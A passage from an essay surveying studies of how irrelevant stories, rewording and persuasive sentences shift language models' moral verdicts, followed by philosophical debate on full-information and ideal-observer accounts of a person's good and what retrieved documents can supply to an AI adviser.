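Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of irrelevant text in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They chose 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In one set of tests, the model read a story, the word "Later", and then a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

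After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B became over 30 percentage points less likely to follow the moral rule, even in clear-cut cases like this one. But pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to follow the rule. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the rate in clear-cut cases by at most a little over 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop must have come from reading any story at all.

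Unpleasant stories also made Qwen3 4B over 20 points more likely to call other people's everyday acts wrong. The stories had no statistically significant effect of this kind on how GPT-4.1, the only commercial model in the study, judged other people. Images had similar but much weaker effects on the two models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them.

Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw and colleagues did not test people on the same cases, so their study can't show whether models are more easily distracted than people.

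Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and increased it in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in clear-cut cases but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a story about an untidy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood and influenced their decision. The model was predicting what someone would do after such an experience, but the researchers wanted to know what the model itself would choose.

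### The same dilemma in other words

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model make three types of edit. Some changed a small detail such as the weather. Others retold the dilemma from a different point of view, or added a persuasive sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

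The table shows how often a model's verdict after each edit differed from its most common answer in three runs on the original. The last column shows how often those three runs did not all give the same answer.

| Model | Small detail | Point of view | Persuasive sentence | Original runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
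| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the changes after small edits to the models' ordinary inconsistency. The last column overstates that inconsistency, however. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a fourth run on the original would differ from the majority of the first three only one third to two thirds as often as the column suggests. That would be about 3 to 6% of the time across the four models, compared with 7.5% after small edits. The irrelevant details therefore probably had a small effect of their own.

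Retelling the dilemma had a much larger effect. Changing it to the third person altered 27.3% of verdicts. A version that stayed in the first person but mainly dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" altered 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing cues that identify the forum to the models, rather than from changing the narrator's point of view. The forum's members usually side with the person asking.

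Verdicts that blamed nobody were especially unstable, changing 54% of the time. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed neither of them. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him.

### Recognizing what matters

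Newer models seem better at recognizing relevant facts among irrelevant ones. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) raised the concern that moral tests may make models look more capable than they are by pointing out the important features in advance. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then repeated the test with irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories, or the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used.

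A program scored how similar in meaning each model's lists were with and without the added text. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same.

Beating the score for unrelated cases is fairly easy, and lists for the same case could do it even if one important feature had disappeared. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time. And they tested the features that models list, not the verdicts they reach. A model might correctly list the children's deaths as relevant and the colour of the packets as irrelevant, but still give the colour some weight in its recommendation. However, the eight models were mostly newer and much larger than the ones Shaw and colleagues tested,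 and they reasoned at length, so their verdicts may be steadier too.

### Who decides which facts are relevant?

Before they could score a model, the researchers in each of these studies had to decide which facts were relevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Firth avoided the same problem by giving his observer every fact. Researchers can't do that, so they used various substitutes.

Jin and colleagues varied features that matter in contractualism, a theory that judges acts by what the people affected could agree to, and took the majority's verdict as correct. Pyatkin and colleagues treated a fact as relevant if it changed Delphi's verdict, which risks circularity, because any fact that misleads the model then counts as relevant. Shaw and colleagues screened their stories by hand, removing serious events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.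 They concede that relevance is subjective. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases edited by Kilov and colleagues and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 edits by van Nuenen and Sachdeva and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict.

Sauter and Schirmer chose changes that psychologists had found to affect people's moral judgements. Such an effect isn't enough to make a fact relevant, because the smell of cinnamon rolls affects people's behaviour too. The relevance of two of their three changes is also open to dispute. A strict utilitarian would give a hostage's life the same weight whoever the hostage was related to, while many people think they owe more to their families. Describing the screams may add no new fact, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified. But Brandt and Railton both wanted a person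 to have the facts vividly in mind, and on their view a vivid description could correct a judgement that had given the hostages' fear too little weight.

The problem is easier when the user supplies the values, as Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. Once the donor has decided to save as many children as possible, whether a piece of news affects that number is a factual question. Researchers could also ask people with different moral views to classify the facts before giving them to a model, and keep only the facts they classify the same way. This would make the scores easier to defend but leave out disputed facts, which are often the ones people want advice about.

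### What a document brings besides its facts

Retrieval makes the second half of the standard harder to meet, because every document has a tone, a point of view and many incidental details as well as the relevant facts. Suppose a journal reports the tablet trial in two plain sentences, while a newspaper opens its story with a mother whose baby died although she used the tablets. Both report the same trial result. The trial's figures already count the baby's death, so the mother's story should not further affect the choice of a donor who wants to save the most children.

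If the model reads the newspaper story and recommends the nurses, it has reached the right verdict, but perhaps because of the mother rather than the trial's result. One test is to change the result in the story from 1 death prevented to 6 and leave the rest alone. If the model still recommended the nurses, it would probably be responding to the story's tone. It would then give bad advice whenever a sad story accompanied a good result.

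Tone can sometimes be evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that in their persuasive sentences, new moral evidence is hard to separate from the way someone presents it. If everyone the narrator asked thinks he overreacted, perhaps he did. Similarly, a hesitant trial report may reflect real doubts about the data. A model should give tone some weight, but much less than the result.

Shaw and colleagues suggest collecting the facts separately from making the decision, and cutting the prompt down to the core facts of the case. One model could read the newspaper and pass on the trial's size and result, and another could make the recommendation without seeing the story. But the first model would have to select the relevant facts, and it might leave out something important, such as the families' complaints about the nurses.

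None of these experiments used retrieved documents, so it is uncertain how often a document's style changes a verdict in practice. The many relevant facts in a long report might weaken the effect of its tone. But twenty pages also contain far more incidental text than a story about a picnic does.

### An experiment with four arms

To compare an idealization instruction with supplied information directly, researchers could give the same moral cases to a model in four arms: with neither, with the instruction only, with the information only, and with both. In the two arms with information, the model would sometimes read a relevant fact and sometimes an irrelevant one, in documents of similar length and tone. For the donor's question, with invented results, the share of runs that recommend the nurses might look like this:

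| | No document | Document with the trial result | Document about the new packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Told to be an ideal observer | 15% | 85% | 35% |

Without the instruction, the trial raises the share by 60 percentage points and the packets raise it by 5, a difference of 55. With the instruction, the trial raises it by 70 points and the packets by 20, a difference of 50. The instruction therefore increases the trial's effect by 10 points and the packets' effect by 15. Testing only relevant facts would have made the instruction look like an improvement.

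In many of the cases, the decisive fact should date from after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise the model may already have the fact in its weights, and then even the arms without documents would have the information. Researchers could also use invented programmes and write each trial report in two versions, one favouring the nurses and one the tablets. A model that hasn't read the report would then match its finding half the time on average, as with the hospital's coin toss. Cases from before the cutoff would still help test whether the instruction draws out facts the model has stored.

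Several controls would be necessary:

- **A neutral instruction.** Any change to a prompt can alter verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed 22.5% of verdicts just by moving the same instructions to the system prompt. The arms without the ideal-observer instruction should therefore have another of similar length in the same place.
- **Repeated runs.** Irrelevant facts can push verdicts in either direction, so researchers should average the size of the changes regardless of direction. They should then subtract the changes that occur when nothing has been added.
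- **A factual question.** Researchers should also ask which programme prevents more deaths. If the model answers correctly but recommends the other programme, it has failed at integration. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control inside models, comparing 73 pairs of moral prompts with 32 descriptive pairs, because a component that seems to respond to moral content may only be responding to the word "morally".

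Halawi and colleagues varied both the prompt and the information in their forecasting tests, where later events showed which answers were right. Existing studies of moral judgements cover parts of this design. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), giving GPT-4o personas with different politics or personalities changed how much it blamed people in moral dilemmas. This is close to the instruction-only arm, because the personas added no facts about the case. Shaw and colleagues gave models irrelevant stories along with an instruction to ignore them.

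Sauter and Schirmer combined instructions with facts that many people would consider relevant. They told Llama 3.1 8B to play down or emphasize the stated benefits, the distress or the family tie, and found it hard to word a prompt that worked reliably across dilemmas. Their instructions named the type of fact to emphasize, whereas an ideal-observer instruction leaves the model to work that out. None of these studies ran all four arms on the same cases with matched relevant and irrelevant facts, so they can't show whether such an instruction helps a model use a fact it has just read.

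## Which parts of full information cannot be supplied as text?

Text can't supply everything a fully informed adviser would know. A search returns only what someone has recorded, so it misses private thoughts, most of the future, and preferences people haven't formed yet. Several philosophers argue that a written account also leaves out what a life is like for the person living it. Their arguments concern an adviser who is an improved version of the person advised, so some of them don't apply to a language model, which doesn't have to be that person.

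Suppose a 35-year-old lawyer asks a model whether to leave her firm and join a convent. The model can find the convent's rules, figures on how many novices stay, and hundreds of memoirs by nuns and former nuns. Her ideal adviser would also know what each life would be like for her.

### Knowing what a life is like

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, his argument starts from two claims. People can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The lawyer's adviser could try to learn about her possible lives in three ways:

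1. The adviser reads about each life without living it. If the first claim is right, this is not enough for some lives.
2. The adviser lives the lives one after another. The earlier lives then affect the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Nobody can sample all their possible first kisses, because after one kiss the next is no longer a first.
3. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

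Forgetting keeps the order of the lives from affecting how each one feels, but at the end the adviser has to remember them all, and remembering the convent alongside forty other lives may be nothing like living there. A faith that once felt certain might seem like one option among many. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Requiring a sane adviser may not help, because anyone similar enough to the lawyer to set the standard for her good might go mad too.

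Even without these difficulties, the lawyer might have too many fully informed selves to advise her. Her outlook will change as she ages, so her fully informed self at 35 may disagree with the one at 60. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for how much each one counts.

*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer gwern, replies that Sobel's argument only works if the adviser never makes a mistake, because an adviser who may err can judge lives on incomplete experience, as people do. gwern describes two theses that make similar arguments. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives, like a ranking of ice cream flavours, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa rejects Sobel's first claim, arguing that an adviser who knows the facts about a life can assess it without adopting the viewpoint of the person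 living it.

Easy comparisons support these replies. One reader of gwern's summary pointed out that we can know a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings by angry baboons without living through both. But Sobel's argument requires only that some comparisons be impossible, and the choice between law and the convent could be one of them. Another reader suggested that such lives may be incomparable. On this view, a theory of a person's good can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified.

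### Reports in place of experience

A model cannot experience convent life by reading memoirs, however many it reads. If Sobel's first claim is right, the model therefore lacks something the ideal adviser needs. But the lawyer's good depends on what she would want if she knew both lives, and the model only has to predict what she would want. Similarly, Kawall's zoologist can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocating.

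Other people's reports can support such predictions. Sobel notes that visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. If 90 of 100 people who share someone's tastes in food love pineapple, a model that has never tasted anything can still predict that this person will probably love it too.

The method works less well when a choice changes the values of the person making it. Suppose that 80 of 100 women who left careers for a convent are glad they did, and that 80 of 100 similar women who kept their careers are glad too. The groups may have differed somewhat from the start, since each woman chose the life that appealed to her, and a careful study could partly correct for that. But the women in each group also judge their choice by values they acquired after making it, and the lawyer couldn't learn which values to judge by from a thousand more reports from each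 group.

### A parliament of possible selves

crazy88 and the co-author ask whether Sobel's objections also defeat Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They think that it has an easier task than a theory of value does. A theory that defines what is good for a person must give a plausible answer in every case, while Yudkowsky's AI system only needs to discover what is good for the person with reasonable accuracy.

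They suggest that the system could use a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system would simulate versions of the lawyer that start from different ages and develop in different ways. Some of these versions would join the parliament and settle their disagreements by voting and trading with one another. The members might include a nun of 60, a judge, and a woman who left the convent after two years. Nobody would need to forget anything, because each member would live only one life.

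The parliament has its own problems. No member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, so members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own lives. If most of the lawyer's possible lives would drive her mad, most members selected at random would be mad. The creators of accurate simulations might also owe them something. crazy88 and the co-author add that the parliament may not answer Sobel's last objection, that an adviser used to a far better existence might think the actual person better off dead.

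A user can already have a language model write speeches for the nun, the judge and the woman who left. These speeches might remind the lawyer of something she had overlooked, but they would be portrayed knowledge, because the model has no accurate simulation of her at 60. Memoirs by real nuns and judges would be better evidence because the writers lived those lives, although none of them was the lawyer.

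### Would the advice have authority?

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) begins with cases where information clearly improves desires. For example, a man who wants to see someone hanged loses the desire when he learns that he has been looking at the defence lawyer, not the accused. Here a single fact changes one desire, but an adviser who knew every fact would have changed much more. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes Loeb's objection that such an adviser would differ so much from the actual person that the adviser's wishes hardly seem relevant to that person's good.

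According to gwern, Loeb also objects that learning enough would take lifetimes. gwern replies that a sufficiently powerful agent need not have human limits. That may answer the objection about time, but it makes the objection about relevance harder to answer, because a mind that could hold all the facts would be even less like the lawyer's.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) discusses choices like the lawyer's, such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life. Norlin (1995) reviewed the article and identified two arguments in it.

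Rosati first argues that a fully informed adviser's wishes may lack authority for a person, because a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her adviser must empathize with them, and may then want her to stop. If the woman has no such empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

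Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the adviser's wishes do connect with something she cares about. This answer works well for people who have such ideals, but less well for someone who is content to be tactless.

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes no sense. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others takes a different sort of person than fully appreciating a life of indifference to them. An adviser who could do both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either life. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

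The second argument is a minor problem for a model with documents. The model can describe both lives without having a personality that prefers one of them, because it can take its values from the user, as Giubilini and Savulescu propose. The first argument is a bigger problem, since the lawyer may not care what a system concludes from 500 memoirs. But the model can show her the passages that most affected its advice, and she can respond to them with her own feelings. If a memoir makes her want to join the convent, that desire is hers, even though she didn't choose the memoir.

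### Settling for less than full information

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only when the adviser must know everything about a person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept the theory if the adviser had to know only what that person is capable of knowing.

Fumagalli defends a theory of this more modest kind, on which satisfying people's informed preferences makes them better off. Informed preferences are the ones people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He distinguishes them from people's actual preferences and from ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He calls the version of the theory based on ideal preferences untenable. He argues that information comes in degrees, and that how much a person needs may depend on who they are and what they are choosing.

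Retrieved documents could meet this modest standard. Someone still has to decide how much information is enough, and a lifelong vow presumably requires more than a choice of restaurant. Critics also say that the same person's choices can support several conflicting accounts of their informed preferences. Fumagalli replies that the evidence often rules out some of these accounts. Suppose a shopper would pay between £4 and £7 for a mug, depending on how the seller words the offer. An adviser can't say exactly what the mug is worth to the shopper, but can still say that £3 is a good price and £9 is too much.

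### Why should idealized responses matter?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why a theory that bases a person's good on their desires should improve those desires first. Sobel quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. People keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and charging the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if informed desires are better because they detect what is good more reliably, the good must exist independently of desires, which contradicts the theory's central claim.

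Sobel replies that the ideal adviser understands each option more accurately. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage only as she imagines it. An accurate forecast would let her form a desire about the marriage she would actually have. Sobel compares this with an ice cream tasting. Tasters cleanse their palates so that traces of toothpaste or the previous flavour don't distort the taste of the next. The organizers can see why this helps without knowing which flavour will win.

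Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the two still disagreed. Sobel's reply also raises a problem for his own view. He concedes that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast accurately, and in his 1994 paper he doubts that anyone could accurately forecast all the lives open to them. He still considers theories based on informed desires the most plausible available.

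Enoch's question hardly affects the donor choosing between nurses and water tablets. The number of deaths each programme prevents doesn't depend on anyone's response, so giving the model the trial report is like charging the watch. The question would matter if someone claimed that a programme was good because a well-informed model had approved of it, but the donor doesn't need to claim that.

### Competing ways to idealize

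In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He asks which idealized version has this authority. The person could be idealized by giving them full information or a more vivid imagination, by having copies of them debate at length, or by removing desires they would rather not have. These methods may lead to different values, and on this view there is no independent truth to show which are correct.

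The person could choose the procedure, but people may have conflicting preferences about procedures too. Those preferences would also go unexamined, although the procedure examines all the others. Leaving the choice to the idealized person is circular, because producing that person already requires a procedure.

Carlsmith finds full information the most appealing procedure but doubts it settles enough. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe prefers a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors to a world of happy puppies, and can't explain why in terms the actual Joe understands. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or lost touch with everything Joe cares about.

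In a less exotic case, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Full information seems to include reading the novel. If he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes, but now he regards it as brainwashing. Carlsmith also argues that if imperfect knowledge of the world doesn't determine how someone should resolve a conflict between two basic values, perfect knowledge doesn't either.

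If a model reads the novel for the altruist, his values stay intact. The model could tell him what the novel argues and how it affects readers. He would then know a lot about the novel without having read it, and could decide whether to read it.

### Choosing the documents and their order

Carlsmith worries that someone who learns the same things in a different order might end up with different values. On a factual question, order shouldn't matter. Let O(F) be the odds that a claim F is true before reading anything, and let D₁ and D₂ be two documents. After reading both, the odds should be:

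*O(F | D₁, D₂) = O(F) × [P(D₁ | F) / P(D₁ | not F)] × [P(D₂ | F, D₁) / P(D₂ | not F, D₁)]*

The order of the documents should not affect the conclusion. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one document multiplies the odds by 4, and an independent document halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1 in either order. If rearranging the documents changes a model's answer to a factual question, the model has made a mistake in at least one of those orders. Users can test for this by shuffling the documents. Three documents have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so users can test only a sample when there are more than a few documents.

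No similar formula covers a change of values. If the lawyer wants to join the convent when she reads a happy memoir first, but to stay away when she reads a bitter one first, neither order is clearly right. Carlsmith mentions a test that might help, whether an influence would have worked regardless of its content. If she always favours the life she read about first, she has reason to discount the effect.

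Someone or something must also select the documents. If 100 documents are relevant and the model reads ten, there are about 17 trillion possible selections. The search engine's ranking, the wording of the query and the company's settings influence which documents the model gets. In adaptive search, the order in which the model reads the documents also affects the selection. A model that starts with the bitter memoir may search next for abuse in convents, while one that starts with the happy memoir may look up the daily prayers.

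Carlsmith partly tolerates competing idealizations, which may still agree about a lot. For instance, none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks or torturing cats. The lawyer could apply the same idea by asking the model several times, varying which information she includes and its order. If every answer advises her to spend a month at the convent before resigning, but the answers disagree about whether she should stay for life, she can rely more on the advice to spend a month there. All the answers could still share an error from the model's training.

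A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. Carlsmith considers this reasonable. The lawyer could read a few documents, then ask for what she wants to know next. She would have more control over what she reads, but her early reading could still influence her later choices.

### What no search returns

Some facts are missing only because nobody has written them down. Perhaps two novices left the convent last spring and nobody recorded why. As with a one-sided record, someone can often fill the gap by asking. The lawyer could telephone the former novices and type up their answers for the model to read. Better retrieval would not find their reasons, because no existing document contains them.

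Private states of mind are harder to put into text. The prioress may have doubts about the lawyer that she would admit if asked, or that she would hide. She may not have put them into words even for herself. Her statements are evidence of what she thinks, but a model that had read every statement she ever made could still be wrong about her thoughts.

Future consequences cannot be supplied as text because no records of them exist yet. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, note that a computer applying a consequentialist principle would need information about how every option would affect everyone in the long run. They doubt that anyone could obtain this information, and the calculation might be impossible even with it. Considering only some people or a shorter period would make the task easier, but that choice would need a justification.

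A model can give a probability for each step in a chain of events, but the probability of the whole chain falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). An omniscient observer would know which steps would happen.

Facts about the lawyer's own values are also difficult to retrieve. Her letters and diaries may show what she cares about, but not how much of one thing she would give up for another. Fumagalli lists methods researchers can use to find out, such as hypothetical choices, eye-tracking that shows whether people looked at all their options, and factual questions that test whether they understood those options. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, or to leave the decision to a coin toss. They prefer this method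 because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each one matters.

A model could use a similar method in conversation by asking the lawyer to choose between imaginary lives. But some of the preferences it is looking for may not exist yet. Fumagalli cites the economist Douglas Bernheim, who thinks that people often weigh the aspects of an experience only when they have to choose. The model's questions might then help form the preference they are meant to discover, and that preference might depend on which questions the model asks.

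### Ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient will get a newly available kidney. He has no time to read the charts, is too groggy to think clearly, and presumably likes some patients more than others. His situation illustrates ignorance, confusion and bias, three common sources of moral error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore require an ideal observer to be informed, rational and impartial.

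Supplying information directly addresses ignorance. The two philosophers cite the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued that the public would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and a 1976 study that supported him. They propose giving people different amounts of information about kidney patients and measuring how their judgements change.

More information can make confusion worse. To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra features may have confused them. But the feature might really matter more in that context, so the test isn't conclusive. If confusion is the cause, a shorter summary or more time to reason may help more than another document.

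Bias can also be a reason to withhold information. If the surgeon doesn't know a patient's race or religion, it can't directly influence his decision, though it can still do so indirectly, since a postcode may suggest race or wealth. To measure this, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney. Checking for bias therefore requires information that the person making the decision should not have. Firth's observer could know a patient's race without favouring anyone, but a surgeon or a model may judge more fairly without knowing it.

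Information can reduce bias indirectly. In Carlsmith's example, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject that passion if she learned it came from a wish to impress a friend. A surgeon might similarly correct himself after seeing figures on his past decisions. In both cases, the information helps only if the person is willing to act on it.

### What each method contributes to Firth's observer

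The table shows what each method can contribute to Firth's six traits. For "dispassionate", the entries are about how much emotional text sways a model's verdict, since it can do so even if the model feels nothing.

| Firth's trait | Retrieval | Tools | Extended inference | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | Adds recorded facts that the weights lack, along with any errors in the sources | Return new records and calculate results | Recovers some stored facts but adds no outside evidence | Adds no facts, but may prompt a search |
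| Omnipercipient | Puts facts together in the context, where the model may still overlook some | Sort and compare more records than the model could read | Joins facts and works out their consequences | Can direct the model to a particular source or section |
| Disinterested | Can add the views of everyone affected, or of only one side | Can remove names and other identifying details | May reduce the influence of personal details, on limited evidence | Can ask for equal treatment, without ensuring it |
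| Dispassionate | Often adds emotional text | Can reduce a document to its figures | Can weaken the effect of an irrelevant story without removing it | Does not reliably stop irrelevant stories from having an effect |
| Consistent | Helps if the documents stay the same, and can harm if they change | Repeat calculations exactly and can test different document orders | Made some models' verdicts steadier in small tests | Can fix the wording of the task, though other wording may change the verdict |
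| Otherwise a normal human being | Adds accounts of ordinary people's lives | Can analyse surveys of what people think matters | Adds no human experience | Can produce the voice of an average person |
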